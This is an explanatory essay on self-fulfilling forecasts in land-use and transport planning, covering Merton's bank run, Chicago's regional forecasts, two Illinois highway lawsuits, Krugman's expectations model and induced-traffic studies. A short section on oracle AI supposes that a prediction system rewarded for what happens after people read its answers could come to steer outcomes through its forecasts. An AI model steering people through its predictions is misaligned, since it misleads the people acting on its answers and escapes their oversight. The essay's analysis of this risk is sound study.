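# Self-fulfilling planning forecasts and what they teach about AI oracles

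## What does it mean for a forecast to cause what it predicts?

A self-fulfilling forecast helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. Land-use and infrastructure planning is a likely source of examples, because governments build roads, sewers and power lines for the growth they expect, and growth tends to go where that infrastructure is. Sociologists named the general pattern in the 1940s. Economists and computer scientists have since worked out some of its mathematics, and AI safety researchers encountered it when they asked what would happen if people acted on the answers of a very capable prediction machine.

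In an invented town, the council asks its planners how many households the town will have in twenty years, and it acts on their forecast by a fixed rule. If they forecast 60,000 or more, the council builds a trunk road and a main sewer, developers build along them, and the town ends up with 80,000 households. If they forecast fewer, the council builds neither, and the town ends up with 40,000.

Suppose the planners publish a forecast of 80,000 households. The road and the sewer are built, and twenty years later the census counts 80,000. Had they published 40,000, the census would have counted 40,000. Comparing the forecast with the census would give the planners a perfect score in both cases, even though the higher forecast leads to a town twice as large that still owes money for its sewer.

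The town's reaction function is the rule that gives, for each forecast the planners might publish, the outcome that would then follow. Write f for the published forecast and R(f) for the number of households that results:

- R(f) = 80,000 if f is 60,000 or more
- R(f) = 40,000 if f is less than 60,000

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still true after the planners publish it and people act on it, that is, if R(f) = f. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point of R. This town has two, 40,000 and 80,000.

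Accuracy still rules out most forecasts. If planners forecast 50,000, the road isn't built and the forecast is 10,000 too high. If they forecast 60,000, the road is built and the forecast is 20,000 too low. Planners who want to be accurate will therefore choose 40,000 or 80,000, but they need some other reason to prefer one of these, such as whether the region is short of homes or what farmland the road would cross.

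A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes it less true. This can happen if the council has the opposite attitude to growth. A forecast of 60,000 or more households alarms it, and it passes a growth cap that holds the town to 40,000. A lower forecast alarms nobody, so there is no cap and 80,000 households come. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong by at least 20,000, because forecasts of 60,000 or more are too high and lower ones are too low.

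| Published forecast | Households if a high forecast gets the road built | Households if a high forecast triggers the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 40,000 (forecast correct) | 80,000 (forecast 40,000 too low) |
| 50,000 | 40,000 (forecast 10,000 too high) | 80,000 (forecast 30,000 too low) |
| 60,000 | 80,000 (forecast 20,000 too low) | 40,000 (forecast 20,000 too high) |
| 80,000 | 80,000 (forecast correct) | 40,000 (forecast 40,000 too high) |

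Planners who tried to learn from their mistakes would alternate between two wrong forecasts. They would publish 80,000 and see 40,000, then publish 40,000 and see 80,000. This happens because the town's response jumps suddenly at 60,000. If the response changed gradually with the forecast, some number in between would come true, and theorists have proved how far that result extends.

Hoem (1973), in *Levels of Error in Population Forecasts*, written at Norway's Central Bureau of Statistics, called the tendencies of forecasts to fulfil or defeat themselves "publication effects" and argued that accuracy cannot be the only aim of a population forecast, or even the main one. If a pessimistic forecast provokes people into preventing what it describes, its failure to come true makes it no less valuable for planning. *The Making of the Future*, Hsing's review of forecasting methods in planning,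 makes the same point with the example of a city that is forecast to decline. If the planners stop the decline, the forecast turns out wrong because they succeeded.

### Merton's bank and the planners' town

The sociologist Merton named the pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with a story about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound and well run, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens others into joining it, and within two days the bank fails. Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. In the terms of the town example, the comet's reaction function is flat, which means every forecast leads to the same outcome. Exactly one forecast is therefore correct, and the astronomer only has to find it.

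Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" which then makes the false belief come true. The belief must be false at first. In his example, a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent causes a run that closes it. The bank would have survived without the rumour, but whoever started the rumour could later point to the locked doors as proof of having been right all along. Merton called this a "reign of error".

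The town's forecast resembles the rumour about the bank, since in both cases opposite beliefs can each make themselves true. The bank stays sound if people believe it is sound and fails if they believe it is insolvent. But the rumour was false when it spread, and an auditor could have refuted it by checking the ledgers. No present record can refute a forecast of 80,000 households in twenty years. One could call that forecast false because the town would not grow that much if the council never built the road, but by the same reasoning a forecast of 40,000 is just as false because the town would outgrow it if the council did.

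Sociologists noticed the same problem in their own cases. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) uses the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand, but it would have dispersed had the police held off. Biggs therefore replaces "false" with "false or arbitrary", where an arbitrary belief is one that could have been different and would then have created a different reality. This gives a usable test, which is whether the outcome would change if only the belief were different. It would in the town example but not in the comet example.

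Biggs also adds a condition that Merton had left implicit. At least some of the people involved must misread the causation, as the depositors did when they took the bank's collapse as evidence that it had been unsound from the start. This excludes plain conventions, such as driving on the left in Britain, which everybody knows rest on shared expectations. A council makes the depositors' mistake if it looks at the census and credits its planners with foresight. But a council that published 80,000 to attract developers understands the causation, and its forecast did just as much to produce the growth. Both conditions are therefore too narrow for planning, because they would exclude planners who know what their number will do, and those are the people most worth asking about it. That leaves the causal part of the definition, which is that the forecast changed what people did, what they did changed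 the outcome, and a different forecast would have led to a different town.

### Projection, forecast and plan

The council could have taken its number from a projection, a forecast or a plan. Hsing follows the demographer Nathan Keyfitz and the planning scholar Andrew Isserman in separating projections from forecasts. A projection is an "if, then" statement. Hsing's example is that if current rates of birth, death and migration continue, California will have 35 million people in the year 2000. An analyst who writes that sentence has not claimed that the rates will continue, or that there will be 35 million Californians. A forecast states what is most likely to happen, and the forecaster takes responsibility for judging which assumptions will hold. A plan is a decision about what ought to happen.

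Rayer (2008) observes in *Population Forecast Errors* that a projection is, by convention, always correct unless somebody has made a mistake in the arithmetic. A projection can still affect what happens. Suppose a demographer tells the council that the town will have 65,000 households if the growth rate of the last ten years continues. The council builds the road because the number is above 60,000, and 80,000 households come. The demographer made no error and never said that 65,000 households would arrive, but the figure still led the council to build the road. The reaction function applies to whatever number the council acts on, whether the document calls it a "projection" or a "forecast".

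In practice, people use projections as forecasts. Early forecasters called their figures estimates, according to Keyfitz (1984) in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*. Then the birth rate unexpectedly rose in the mid-1940s, and the official agencies were badly embarrassed. Demand for their numbers was too strong for them to stop publishing, so they began calling the numbers projections, which shielded them from blame for the errors. Readers still used the numbers as forecasts, since they could reasonably expect that a census bureau wouldn't choose assumptions it thought silly. Keyfitz called this arrangement a useful fiction.

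Hoem, writing from inside a statistical office, doubted that the people who produce projections believe they are only working out hypotheticals. They choose the most realistic assumptions they can find and recalculate when the population departs from their figures, which would be strange if the exercise were only hypothetical. Hsing adds a reason that may explain more of everyday practice. Planners use projections when the job calls for a forecast because projections have clearer standards to follow and are easier to update. Rayer uses "projection" and "forecast" interchangeably, quoting Keyfitz's earlier remark that "a demographer makes a projection, and his reader uses it as a forecast."

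Forecasts are also hard to separate from plans. Hsing cites the United States' Office of Federal Statistical Policy and Standards, which chose "baseline" projections that left out any change of policy by government or business. Forecasts built on these projections implicitly assumed that communities would accommodate whatever growth was projected, even if they disliked it. In *Are Census Projections Good Assumptions?* (2007), the city planner Williamson describes the wording that results: we must plan to accommodate so many housing units over so many years, based on such-and-such a projection. Williamson argues that planners should instead start from what the town wants to be, then ask how much of the projected demand it should take. Otherwise, a trunk road can get built without anyone clearly having decided that the town should grow, because the demographer only worked out an assumption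 and the council only provided for expected growth.

### Influence and steering

The same loop can occur when the forecaster is an AI. An oracle AI is a system meant only to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own. Researchers have proposed various designs, largely in the hope that such a system would be safer than one that acts in the world. But people ask questions so they can act on the answers. If the council replaces its planners with an oracle and keeps its rule about the road, the reaction function stays the same, and forecasts of 40,000 and 80,000 are both still correct. An oracle that many councils, firms and households consulted could also change outcomes much more than one town's planning office can.

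Influence is any effect of a published prediction on the outcome, and not all influence is manipulation. Almost any forecast that people use has some influence, though it can be too small to matter. Keyfitz thought self-fulfilling forecasts "foreign" to national population forecasting, because so little is known about how a plan acts back on births and migration that the effect can't be distinguished from noise. IBM's plans for a new minicomputer, for example, will not change the birth rate. The effect is more likely to matter when a single town is deciding on a sewer, and Hoem considered self-fulfilment obviously important at least for regional forecasts.

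Steering is a narrower kind of influence, in which somebody chose the prediction, or trained its maker to choose it, because of the outcome it brings about. Suppose two planners in the town both forecast a population of 80,000. One expects the council to build the road, as it usually does, and reports the population that will follow. The other wants the road and publishes the number that will get it built. Only the second planner is steering, even though both forecasts lead to the same road, census count and accuracy score.

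The difference between the two planners shows only in what they would have published under another rule. Suppose the council required a forecast of 90,000 before building the road, and everything else stayed the same. A forecast of 80,000 would then leave the road unbuilt and the town at 40,000. The planner who wants to be right would therefore publish 40,000, the only forecast that would still come true, while the planner who wants the road would publish 90,000 and get the road, but with a forecast that was 10,000 too high.

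Steering need not be secret or corrupt. Hoem describes the "indicative" forecast, which is meant to use its own tendency to come true, and says that French economic planners relied on the idea extensively. Under the original rule, a planner who understood the whole reaction function and chose 80,000 because the region needed homes would also be steering, and would have a perfect record for accuracy. Whether that is acceptable depends on who gave the planner the right to choose and whether the council knew there was a choice.

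A forecast can also steer decisions without being accurate. Rayer quotes the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who wrote that a forecast with a political purpose need not be correct to have its intended effect. Rayer also quotes Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who wrote that an accurate forecast may be counterproductive for planners determined to get a project funded. Such a forecast can serve these planners' purpose even if the predicted households or passengers never arrive.

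Steering is a claim about why a forecast was issued, so the number alone is poor evidence for it. Keyfitz gives the example of the 1975 *Statistical Abstract*, an official American yearbook, which put electricity use at 8,902 kilowatt-hours per person in 1973 and forecast 22,442 by 1990. He argued that a figure from so respected a source was a strong argument for new power stations, and that it became "a condition that had to be met". By the 1982–83 edition, the forecast for 1990 had fallen to 17,000. This suggests influence on policy and a large error, but it does not show that anyone chose the figure to get power stations built. Keyfitz did not claim that anyone had, and asked only for assurance that errors of this kind were innocent. To settle the question, one would need to know which assumptions the forecasters considered and dropped, and who stood to gain from the result. For an oracle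 AI, one would look at how it was trained. If its developers had rewarded earlier answers for what happened after people read them, the system could steer without having anything like a wish.

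## How does a land-use forecast bring about the growth it predicts?

In the invented town, one council read the forecast and applied one rule, but in a real metropolitan area, a regional planning body, a state highway department, dozens of municipalities, and thousands of builders and households each act on numbers they get from someone else. This process is easy to follow in Chicago because its planners publish their methods and two lawsuits brought the paperwork behind its roads into court.

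Federal rules require every metropolitan planning organisation, the body that plans transport for a large American urban area, to forecast land use and travel at least twenty years ahead. The Chicago Metropolitan Agency for Planning (CMAP) does this for Chicago and adopted its latest plan in October 2026.

### From a regional total to a new road

CMAP's planners start with a forecast for the whole region. They carry birth and death rates forward, take a jobs forecast from Moody's Analytics, and adjust migration until the number of workers roughly matches the number of jobs, according to CMAP's *Socioeconomic Forecast*, a draft appendix to the 2026 plan. This gives 8.88 million people in 2050, up from 8.58 million in 2020. Their previous forecast, published in 2022, was more than a million higher for 2050. The planners could also pass a low and a high total to the later steps. In 2020 they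 asked consultants for pessimistic and optimistic job forecasts, but the official figures use the baseline.

Next, the planners divide the regional total among census blocks, often no bigger than a city block. They use UrbanSim, a computer model of where households, employers and housebuilders choose to locate. Planners in New York similarly allocate county totals to small traffic zones (Amaral, 2022). A forecast for a few square miles of farmland can justify a particular road, which a regional total can't. The planners could divide the total several times, under different assumptions about zoning or roads, and publish all the results.

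Engineers then put the local figures into a travel model, which estimates the number of trips, their routes and their delays. If the planners have placed thousands of new households along a country road, the model will predict long queues there in 2050. The state highway department can treat those queues as a shortage of road space and propose an expressway. It could also charge tolls, run buses, accept the queues or ask the municipalities to put the houses elsewhere.

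Once the expressway opens, people living near its junctions can reach more jobs and shops in the same time. Buyers will pay more for homes there, so farmers can sell their land for more and builders want to buy it. The farmers could still refuse to sell, and the municipality could refuse to rezone. CMAP's planners include the effect of travel times on development in their forecast. At roughly five-year intervals, they feed new travel times from the travel model back into UrbanSim, where these affect property prices, housebuilding and the choices of households and firms. Planners who work this way must think that roads have some effect on growth, but the size of that effect has to be measured.

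Years later the census counts the new households, and forecasters fit their next model to the count. CMAP's staff adjusted the current models until they reproduced where households and housing went between 2010 and 2020, which typically took 200 to 500 runs. They also treated recent population growth as one of the things that make a block attractive. If an earlier forecast had led the state to build a road, the growth along that road would now count as evidence for more growth there. The staff measure access to jobs separately, which helps. But highway departments tend to build roads where they already expect growth, so it is hard to tell from the record how many households came because of the road and how many would have come anyway.

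The total number of households in the region stays almost fixed. When CMAP's planners add a road to the model, they move households between blocks without adding any to the region. A forecast could therefore fulfil itself for one county while a neighbouring county lost the same households, and a regional count would not reveal the shift.

### Public works, permits and expectations

A forecast can influence growth through public works, through zoning and permits, or through what private investors expect of one another. These mechanisms often operate together but would fail for different reasons.

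A land-use forecast brings about growth most visibly through public works. Engineers size a sewer or a road for the forecast population, and builders then use the capacity. The same growth would have followed if the government had built the sewer or road for another reason, such as to serve a military base. The forecast made a difference only if a lower one would have led officials to build less or to build somewhere else.

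A forecast can bring about growth through zoning, even without a new road. A municipality that expects 5,000 more households may rezone farmland for them and approve new subdivisions. CMAP encourages municipalities to use its forecast for local planning, water allocation and grant applications. The zoning changes then affect later forecasts, because UrbanSim adds housing only where zoning leaves room for it.

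Municipalities also report proposed developments to a CMAP database that supplies data for the local forecast. CMAP (2025) had recorded 436 qualifying projects so far that year, and it recommended reporting as a way both to get a community's growth into the regional forecasts and to advertise it. A council that rezones land because of one forecast can therefore give the next forecasters a reason to repeat it before anybody has moved in. A council can also stop the growth by keeping its farmland zoned for farming, even after the state has built the road.

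Private investors can act on a forecast even if no government does. A supermarket needs customers, and a housebuilder can charge more for homes near a supermarket, but either may hesitate to go first. If both read that the area will have 80,000 households, each has some reason to expect the other to come. Hsing writes that predicted jobs and markets attract people and firms, especially where governments provide infrastructure in advance. The city planner Brent Toderian, quoted in Strong Towns' *A Reminder for Planners*, goes further and says that projections which prove right are often self-fulfilling. This is his judgement from a career of making projections, and it doesn't establish when expectations are strong enough to matter. Economists have tried to answer that question with a model.

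### When expectations can select the outcome

*History versus Expectations* (Krugman, 1991) examines when shared beliefs can determine which of two possible futures occurs and when past investment has already determined it. In its model, workers choose between two industries. The working-paper version, *History vs. Expectations* (Krugman, 1989), notes that a model of location choice would give similar results.

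In one industry a worker always earns 1. In the other, which Krugman calls X, firms become more productive as the industry grows, so the wage rises with the number of workers, from below 1 if nobody works there to above 1 if everybody does. The economy can therefore settle with everyone in X or no one in X. The tipping point between these outcomes, L*, is where both industries pay the same.

If workers looked only at current wages, the starting point would decide the outcome. X would attract all the workers if it began with more than L*, and lose them all if it began with fewer. If workers could switch at no cost, the starting point would be irrelevant, because each would go wherever they expected the rest to go. Krugman's model falls between these two cases. Moving is costly, and it costs more when many people move at once, so workers weigh the cost against all the extra pay they expect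 in future.

Write L for the number of workers in X, and q for the present value of having a worker in X rather than in the other industry. In the simplest version of the model:

- wage in X = 1 + β(L − L*)
- dL/dt = γq
- dq/dt = rq − β(L − L*)

Here β measures how much each worker in X gains when others join, γ measures how quickly workers move in response to a given benefit, and r is the interest rate. The last equation treats a place in X as an asset whose return, rq, must equal the current wage gap plus any change in the asset's value.

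To see how the economy moves away from the tipping point, look for solutions that grow in proportion to e^(ρt). Substituting this into the equations gives ρ² − rρ + βγ = 0, and therefore

ρ = [r ± √(r² − 4βγ)] / 2

If r² is greater than 4βγ, both values of ρ are positive real numbers. The economy moves steadily away from the tipping point towards the end on the side where it started, so history, meaning where the economy started, determines the outcome. If r² is less than 4βγ, the values are complex numbers and the paths spiral outwards, crossing the tipping point repeatedly. The economy could therefore reach either end from a range of starting points, which Krugman calls the overlap. Either outcome will happen within the overlap if everybody expects it, but history still determines the outcome outside it.

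Krugman's numerical example sets β at 1 and the interest rate r at 0.1, so the overlap exists only if γ is above 0.0025. Doubling r to 0.2 would raise that threshold fourfold, to 0.01, because it is proportional to the square of r.

For land, the choice would be between building at the edge of the town and building somewhere else. A forecast has the most scope to decide the outcome if builders gain a lot from one another's presence, can build quickly, and don't discount future income heavily. If building is slow, returns will stay near their present level for years whatever anybody believes, so builders will follow present returns. The starting point matters too. Most builders would ignore a forecast of 80,000 households for a hamlet far from any sewer, and they would be right to. A new trunk sewer can move the hamlet into the overlap, where a forecast can decide the outcome, or past it,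 where even a forecast of little growth could no longer stop the growth.

Krugman's model shows that beliefs could select the outcome under certain conditions, but it has no forecasters and doesn't explain where the beliefs come from. Krugman points to Rosenstein-Rodan's 1943 "big push" theory of economic development, in which a government's task is to get each firm to expect the others to invest heavily. A credible growth forecast could do this for a town, much as the "indicative" forecasts Hoem described were meant to do for France. But a published forecast is only one influence on builders, who also talk to each other and watch where land is selling.

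Inside the overlap, the model also allows workers to switch back and forth between industries because they expect everyone else to, or to wait for a random date on which they expect a rush into X. Krugman considered most of the random stories "fairly silly" but found nothing in the model to exclude them. A planner who knew r, β and γ exactly would still need to know what people believed to forecast the outcome there.

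### One forecast for two futures

Before an American federal agency approves a major road, it must publish an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act. There the agency must explain why the road is needed, compare it with reasonable alternatives, including building nothing, and describe the environmental effects. Much of the comparison depends on paired forecasts of the area with and without the project, called build and no-build forecasts.

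In 1996 the Federal Highway Administration approved a 12.5-mile toll road through Will County, south-west of Chicago, to extend Interstate 355 to Interstate 80. The Sierra Club and other groups sued and won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (*Sierra Club, Illinois Chapter v. U.S. Department of Transportation*, 1997). The agencies admitted that they had used the same forecast of land use, population and employment for every alternative, including not building the road. Judge Conlon found that this forecast assumed a highway like the proposed one.

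A planner in the invented town would make the same mistake by using 80,000 households both with and without the trunk road. The no-build case would then put the traffic of 80,000 households on a network that would really have to serve half as many, so only the new road could meet the need. Conlon wrote that the agencies' statement created a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and made it impossible to compare the alternatives sensibly. The prophecy is fulfilled on paper, because assuming that the road exists generates the need for it, even if the road never causes a household to move.

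Using one forecast also hides the road's effect on growth. If the forecast is 80,000 households with or without the road, the road appears to bring no new residents and therefore none of their driving. Conlon rejected the agencies' study of ozone pollution partly because they had used a single forecast and so couldn't show how much ozone the toll road would add.

Conlon held that information about the growth the road would cause was crucial to a reasoned choice between alternatives. She did not require the agencies to forecast that growth, but they at least had to explain in the impact statement why they could not study it. They told the court that they had tried and failed, but they had not said so in the statement. Conlon observed that a study looked possible, because the regional planning commission had recently drafted a report on the road's sizable effects. In it, the commission suggested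 that its earlier figures, on which the agencies relied, were too low for a Will County with the toll road. The single population forecast may therefore have been too high for the no-build case and too low for the build case.

The agencies could still have won by showing that existing traffic justified the road, since the law allows that. But they had no analysis of how much the road would shorten journeys, and their evidence on freight was a chart of national trends. Conlon ordered them to produce the missing studies or explain why they could not, but she did not decide whether Illinois should have the road.

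### The road in the appendix

Illinois did build the toll road, and it reappeared some years later in the forecast for another, the proposed Illiana Expressway. The Illiana would have run from Interstate 55 in Will County to Interstate 65 in Lake County, Indiana. The federal, Illinois and Indiana highway agencies studied about 950 square miles around the route, and their consultants forecast that the area's population would grow by 176% and its employment by 225% between 2010 and 2040.

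The regional planning bodies on both sides of the state line objected. The Indiana body had planned for population growth of only 19.8% in its part of the area, and it told the agencies that under its own forecasts, the road would be much less needed. On the Illinois side, CMAP expected Will County's population to grow by 76%, to 1,217,879 in 2040, while the consultants forecast growth of 102%, to 1,366,456.

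These figures came from different kinds of forecast. The consultants made a market-driven forecast, in which they tried to predict where households and firms would go given demand and the policies of individual municipalities. CMAP made a policy-based forecast of where people would live if the region carried out its official plan, GO TO 2040, which directed investment towards existing communities. CMAP's staff wrote in *Recommendation on Proposed Illiana Corridor* (2013) that the state's forecasts essentially showed what was likely to happen if the region did not carry out the plan.

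Illinois's highway department replied that municipalities control land use and might not follow CMAP's plan. That was a reasonable prediction, since CMAP could not make a village refuse a subdivision. But if the state builds an expressway through farmland because it expects the plan to fail, it helps the plan fail. CMAP's lower forecast could also help fulfil itself, because a state that believed it would have less reason to build the road. CMAP was openly trying to influence development too, as its planners had designed the forecast to make transport projects serve the region's goals. The court record does not show that the highway agencies chose their higher forecast to get the road, though that forecast did make the road easier to justify.

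CMAP asked the agencies to run the analysis with both forecasts. They declined, partly because two sets of figures would "confuse readers and potential investors". Environmental groups then sued, and in *Openlands et al v. United States Department of Transportation et al* (2015), Judge Alonso of the same court held that the agencies could lawfully use their own market-driven forecasts. He wrote that rejecting the planning bodies' figures seemed unwise, but the agencies had given "reasonable, if not persuasive" grounds, and he could overturn only an arbitrary choice. The groups also cited census data showing almost no growth in Will County from 2007 to 2013. The judge held that a few slow years did not invalidate a thirty-year forecast, although the agencies might have been wiser to discuss them.

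The agencies lost the argument over the no-build baseline. Their population figure of 1,366,456 came from a document titled as a no-build scenario for the Illiana. In an appendix, the consultants' reasons for expecting so much growth in Will County included continued development around the Interstate 355 extension, a new airport, and "potential construction of the Illiana Expressway". The agencies argued that nobody could plausibly read two lines in an appendix as an assumption that the road would exist. Alonso disagreed, because the consultants had introduced the population figure with the words "for these reasons". He concluded that the no-build forecast "may or does" include the road.

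Alonso then traced the forecasts through the agencies' own account of their method. They had put the population and jobs forecasts into a travel model, used the results to test the road network, and derived the need for the road from that test. In this way they projected that daily truck trips would rise from 87,800 in 2010 to 257,100 in 2040, and truck delays from 480 hours to 2,600. Alonso held that the federal approval was arbitrary and capricious because the need came directly from a faulty no-build analysis, and he sent the statement back to the agencies.

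The same defect undermined the agencies' account of the road's direct effects. They had predicted 17,000 vehicles a day on one existing highway without the Illiana and up to 28,000 with it. But the lower figure might already have included some of the traffic the Illiana would add, so nobody could tell how much that was. Alonso also found that the agencies had failed to address the cost of upgrading rural roads for the new traffic, or the conflict between growth along the route and the regional plans.

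Both cases are good evidence of circular reasoning in official documents, but not that a forecast caused growth, because neither judge measured what any household or builder did. In *Openlands*, the gap of 148,577 people between the consultants' figure and CMAP's combines any people the consultants added because of the road with the whole disagreement over where the region should grow, so the number added because of the road can't be determined.

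CMAP has since moved closer to the highway agencies' side of that disagreement. In its 2022 forecast, the agency still assumed that the region would pursue its policy goals, such as reinvestment in older communities. For 2026 it switched to an approach based on observed trends, current zoning and market conditions, which its public summary, *Socioeconomic forecast*, calls more data-driven and predictive. The staff plan to test policies separately, as departures from this baseline, which makes it easier to distinguish prediction from policy. But the baseline still reflects earlier road decisions, because the staff fitted the new model to growth from 2010 to 2020, including whatever growth the Interstate 355 extension brought to Will County in those years.

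## How strong is the evidence that planning forecasts fulfil themselves?

Neither court in the Illinois cases measured how many households or cars a road attracts. Researchers have, though usually for one part of the process at a time. The evidence is strong that new roads fill with traffic, weaker that they bring residents, and weaker still that a forecast decides whether a government builds a road at all. Land prices rise near planned railway stations before the trains run, but buyers there are responding to a promised railway rather than to a forecast. Nobody seems to have followed one planning forecast from publication to outcome and established what would have happened with a different forecast.

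### Do new roads fill with traffic?

Induced traffic is travel that happens only because of added road capacity. Economists measure it with an elasticity, the percentage rise in traffic that follows a 1% rise in road capacity. An elasticity of 0 means the same traffic spreads over more lanes, while an elasticity of 1 means traffic grows until each lane carries as many vehicles as before.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, estimated this elasticity for interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas, using traffic counts from 1983, 1993 and 2003. They got 0.86 when they compared areas with one another and 1.00 when they compared changes in road space with changes in traffic.

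Both figures could mislead, because highway departments may build roads where they expect traffic. To address this, Duranton and Turner used three old maps: a 1947 plan for the interstate system, the railways of 1898, and the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Areas on these routes tend to have more interstate highway today, but the explorers, for example, could not have chosen their routes in response to the traffic of 1993. The extra roads that the old routes predict are therefore a reasonable substitute for roads assigned by chance, provided the comparison adjusts for each area's geography and population. This method gave an elasticity of 1.03, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2.

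The method excludes roads that governments built because of recent forecasts. It shows a road's effect on traffic regardless of why it was built, and a road built on a bad forecast should attract traffic like any other.

An elasticity of 1 has an odd consequence for forecasters. Suppose engineers forecast that traffic will grow by f per cent and add f per cent more road space. Write g for the growth that would have happened anyway and ε for the elasticity. For small percentages, the growth that follows is

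R(f) = g + εf

If ε is 0.5 and g is 10, only a forecast of 20% comes true. If ε is 1 and g is 0, every forecast comes true. If ε is 1 and g is above 0, traffic exceeds every forecast.

American highway departments built far less than that during the study period. In the average metropolitan area, interstate lane length grew by about 12% between 1983 and 2003, while traffic on it grew by about 105%. At an elasticity of 1.03, the new lanes account for about 13 of those 105 percentage points. The new lanes did induce traffic, but most of the growth had other causes, and a forecaster who predicted the growth would have been right mainly because of those other causes.

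Duranton and Turner attributed 19–29% of the induced traffic to lorries and other commercial vehicles, 9–39% to existing households driving more, 5–21% to people moving into the area, and at most 10% to drivers switching from other roads. They cited their own earlier finding that 10% more road brings 1.3% more people within ten years and 2% within twenty.

That effect is much smaller than the one in the invented town, where one trunk road and a sewer double the number of households. If the twenty-year estimate held for very large changes, doubling a metropolitan area's roads would raise its population by about 15%. A single suburb could grow much more, since it can draw households from its neighbours. But the evidence for self-fulfilling forecasts is much stronger for traffic than for population.

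Earlier traffic research supports the same conclusion. In 1994 SACTRA, a committee that advised the British government on trunk roads, reported that new roads can release demand that congestion had held back. Goodwin, in *Beyond 'Predict and Provide'*, estimates that an average road improvement adds about 10% more traffic in the short run and perhaps 20% in the long run, with wide variation. These are increases on the improved network, so they can't be compared directly with an elasticity. ACCESS's *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments* recounts Mark Hansen's finding that 10% more road capacity in California brought 9% more traffic within three or four years.

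### The newest estimates and their critics

*Highway traffic in Britain* (Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner, 2024) found an even larger response in 218 commuting areas in Great Britain from 2001 to 2020. It used the railways of 1870 much as Duranton and Turner used their old maps, and estimated elasticities of 1.84 for traffic, 0.72 for population and 0.70 for employment.

There is reason to doubt the population figure, which implies that British roads attract several times as many people as American ones. Victorian companies built railways where people lived, and those places are still populous, so an area with many old railways will have both more roads and more residents today. Duranton and Turner controlled for population to deal with this, and without that control their traffic estimate rose from about 1 to 1.32. Garcia-López and colleagues leave out this control in their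 preferred estimates. They also report a traffic elasticity of 1.64 from changes within each area. That estimate avoids the bias from past population, but governments may still build roads where they expect traffic. In Britain, unlike America, the areas that gained most road space tended to have heavy traffic already.

Garcia-López and colleagues also argue, building on a theoretical model by the economist Alex Anas, that even with induced traffic, a wider road makes journeys faster unless population and jobs grow at least in proportion to the road. They cite a Dutch study by Ossokina and colleagues, in which widened roads saved drivers substantial time despite a strong increase in traffic. The Dutch result is evidence against the idea that road-building never relieves congestion. The British estimates support the argument less well, because if traffic grows 1.84% for every 1% of extra road,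 each lane carries more vehicles than before.

Californian officials have had a more practical reason to challenge the one-for-one estimate, because the state treats additional driving as an environmental harm that road builders must offset. One of the state's preferred calculators assumes an elasticity of 1 for freeways. It estimates that 20 new lane miles around Riverside and San Bernardino would add 100 million vehicle miles a year.

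In 2023 the regional planning body for Southern California convened eight experts to discuss whether this was appropriate for toll lanes. Manville (2024), who ran the panel, reports in *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* that they could not agree it was right for any road. The academics mostly accepted it. The practitioners mostly did not, objecting that one average can't describe every road, that older studies found smaller effects, and that driving had been falling in many places.

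Manville accepted that individual roads will depart from the average, but saw no better figure to use. He pointed out that a fall in total driving doesn't show how drivers respond to a new lane. The older studies also often dealt badly with the possibility that traffic leads to road building. One tried to solve this with 19 variables, including the weather and how people voted, but many of these could affect driving directly. Manville concluded that an elasticity of 1 remains appropriate for ordinary lanes.

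He took two difficulties more seriously. States count traffic in different ways, so the underlying data are poor. It is also hard to separate new driving from driving that has moved from another road or time of day. This second difficulty matters a great deal for a local forecast, which can come true because drivers switched from a nearby road. *Updated Estimates of Induced Travel Demand from Roadway Expansions* (2026), from California's transport department (Caltrans), describes a project to adjust the elasticity by area, due to finish on 30 November 2026.

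### Do forecasts get roads built?

A traffic forecast can fulfil itself through a new road only if it affects the decision to build. Duranton and Turner found little sign of this when comparing whole American metropolitan areas. Governments seem to have allocated interstates among them with little regard for existing traffic, and if anything, areas with less demand for travel got more road. But forecast traffic can differ from existing traffic, and a forecast may still determine which side of a city gets the road.

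Næss, Andersen and colleagues (2014), in *Transport modelling in the context of the 'predict and provide' paradigm*, investigated why traffic models so often leave out induced traffic. They interviewed 16 modellers, planners, officials and politicians, nearly all of them in Denmark, and collected 453 questionnaires from Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that expanding roads in congested areas increases traffic overall, so ignorance of the effect does not explain why models omit it.

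The interviews suggested that planners use the models to decide where and when to build a road, having already assumed that it will be built. Four possible routes for a motorway will induce similar amounts of traffic, so leaving induced traffic out of the models barely affects the choice between them. Leaving it out matters a great deal when deciding whether to build a motorway at all, but few people were using the models for that.

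One modeller explained how the forecast date for a motorway tunnel to run out of capacity depends on the assumed growth in traffic. The tunnel would have enough capacity until 2030 if traffic grew by 1% a year, until 2022 at 2%, and only until 2015 at 3%. Politicians who hear that a tunnel has a few years left are likely to start looking for money to expand it. Several interviewees saw the assumed growth rate as the most uncertain part of the forecast.

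The questionnaire evidence is more mixed. Three-quarters of respondents thought forecasts strongly influence which projects win approval, but 56% thought planners often use them to justify projects that politicians have already decided to build. Both can be true, because a minister may choose a bridge for political reasons and still need a forecast to get it through a cost-benefit analysis. A lower forecast might then have stopped the bridge, even though the forecast wasn't why the minister chose it.

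These are opinions, and the people who chose to answer may not be typical. No one checked which roads Denmark would have built under lower forecasts. The study is fairly persuasive evidence that forecasts affect when and where roads are built, because the interviewees could explain how this happens. It is much weaker evidence that forecasts determine whether a road is built.

It does contain the clearest description of a self-consistent forecast by a forecaster. A chief consultant at the Danish Road Directorate explained that the national growth figures already include induced traffic. Without a wider road there would be no room for that growth, the consultant said, "but if we expand it, then we get the growth we expect."

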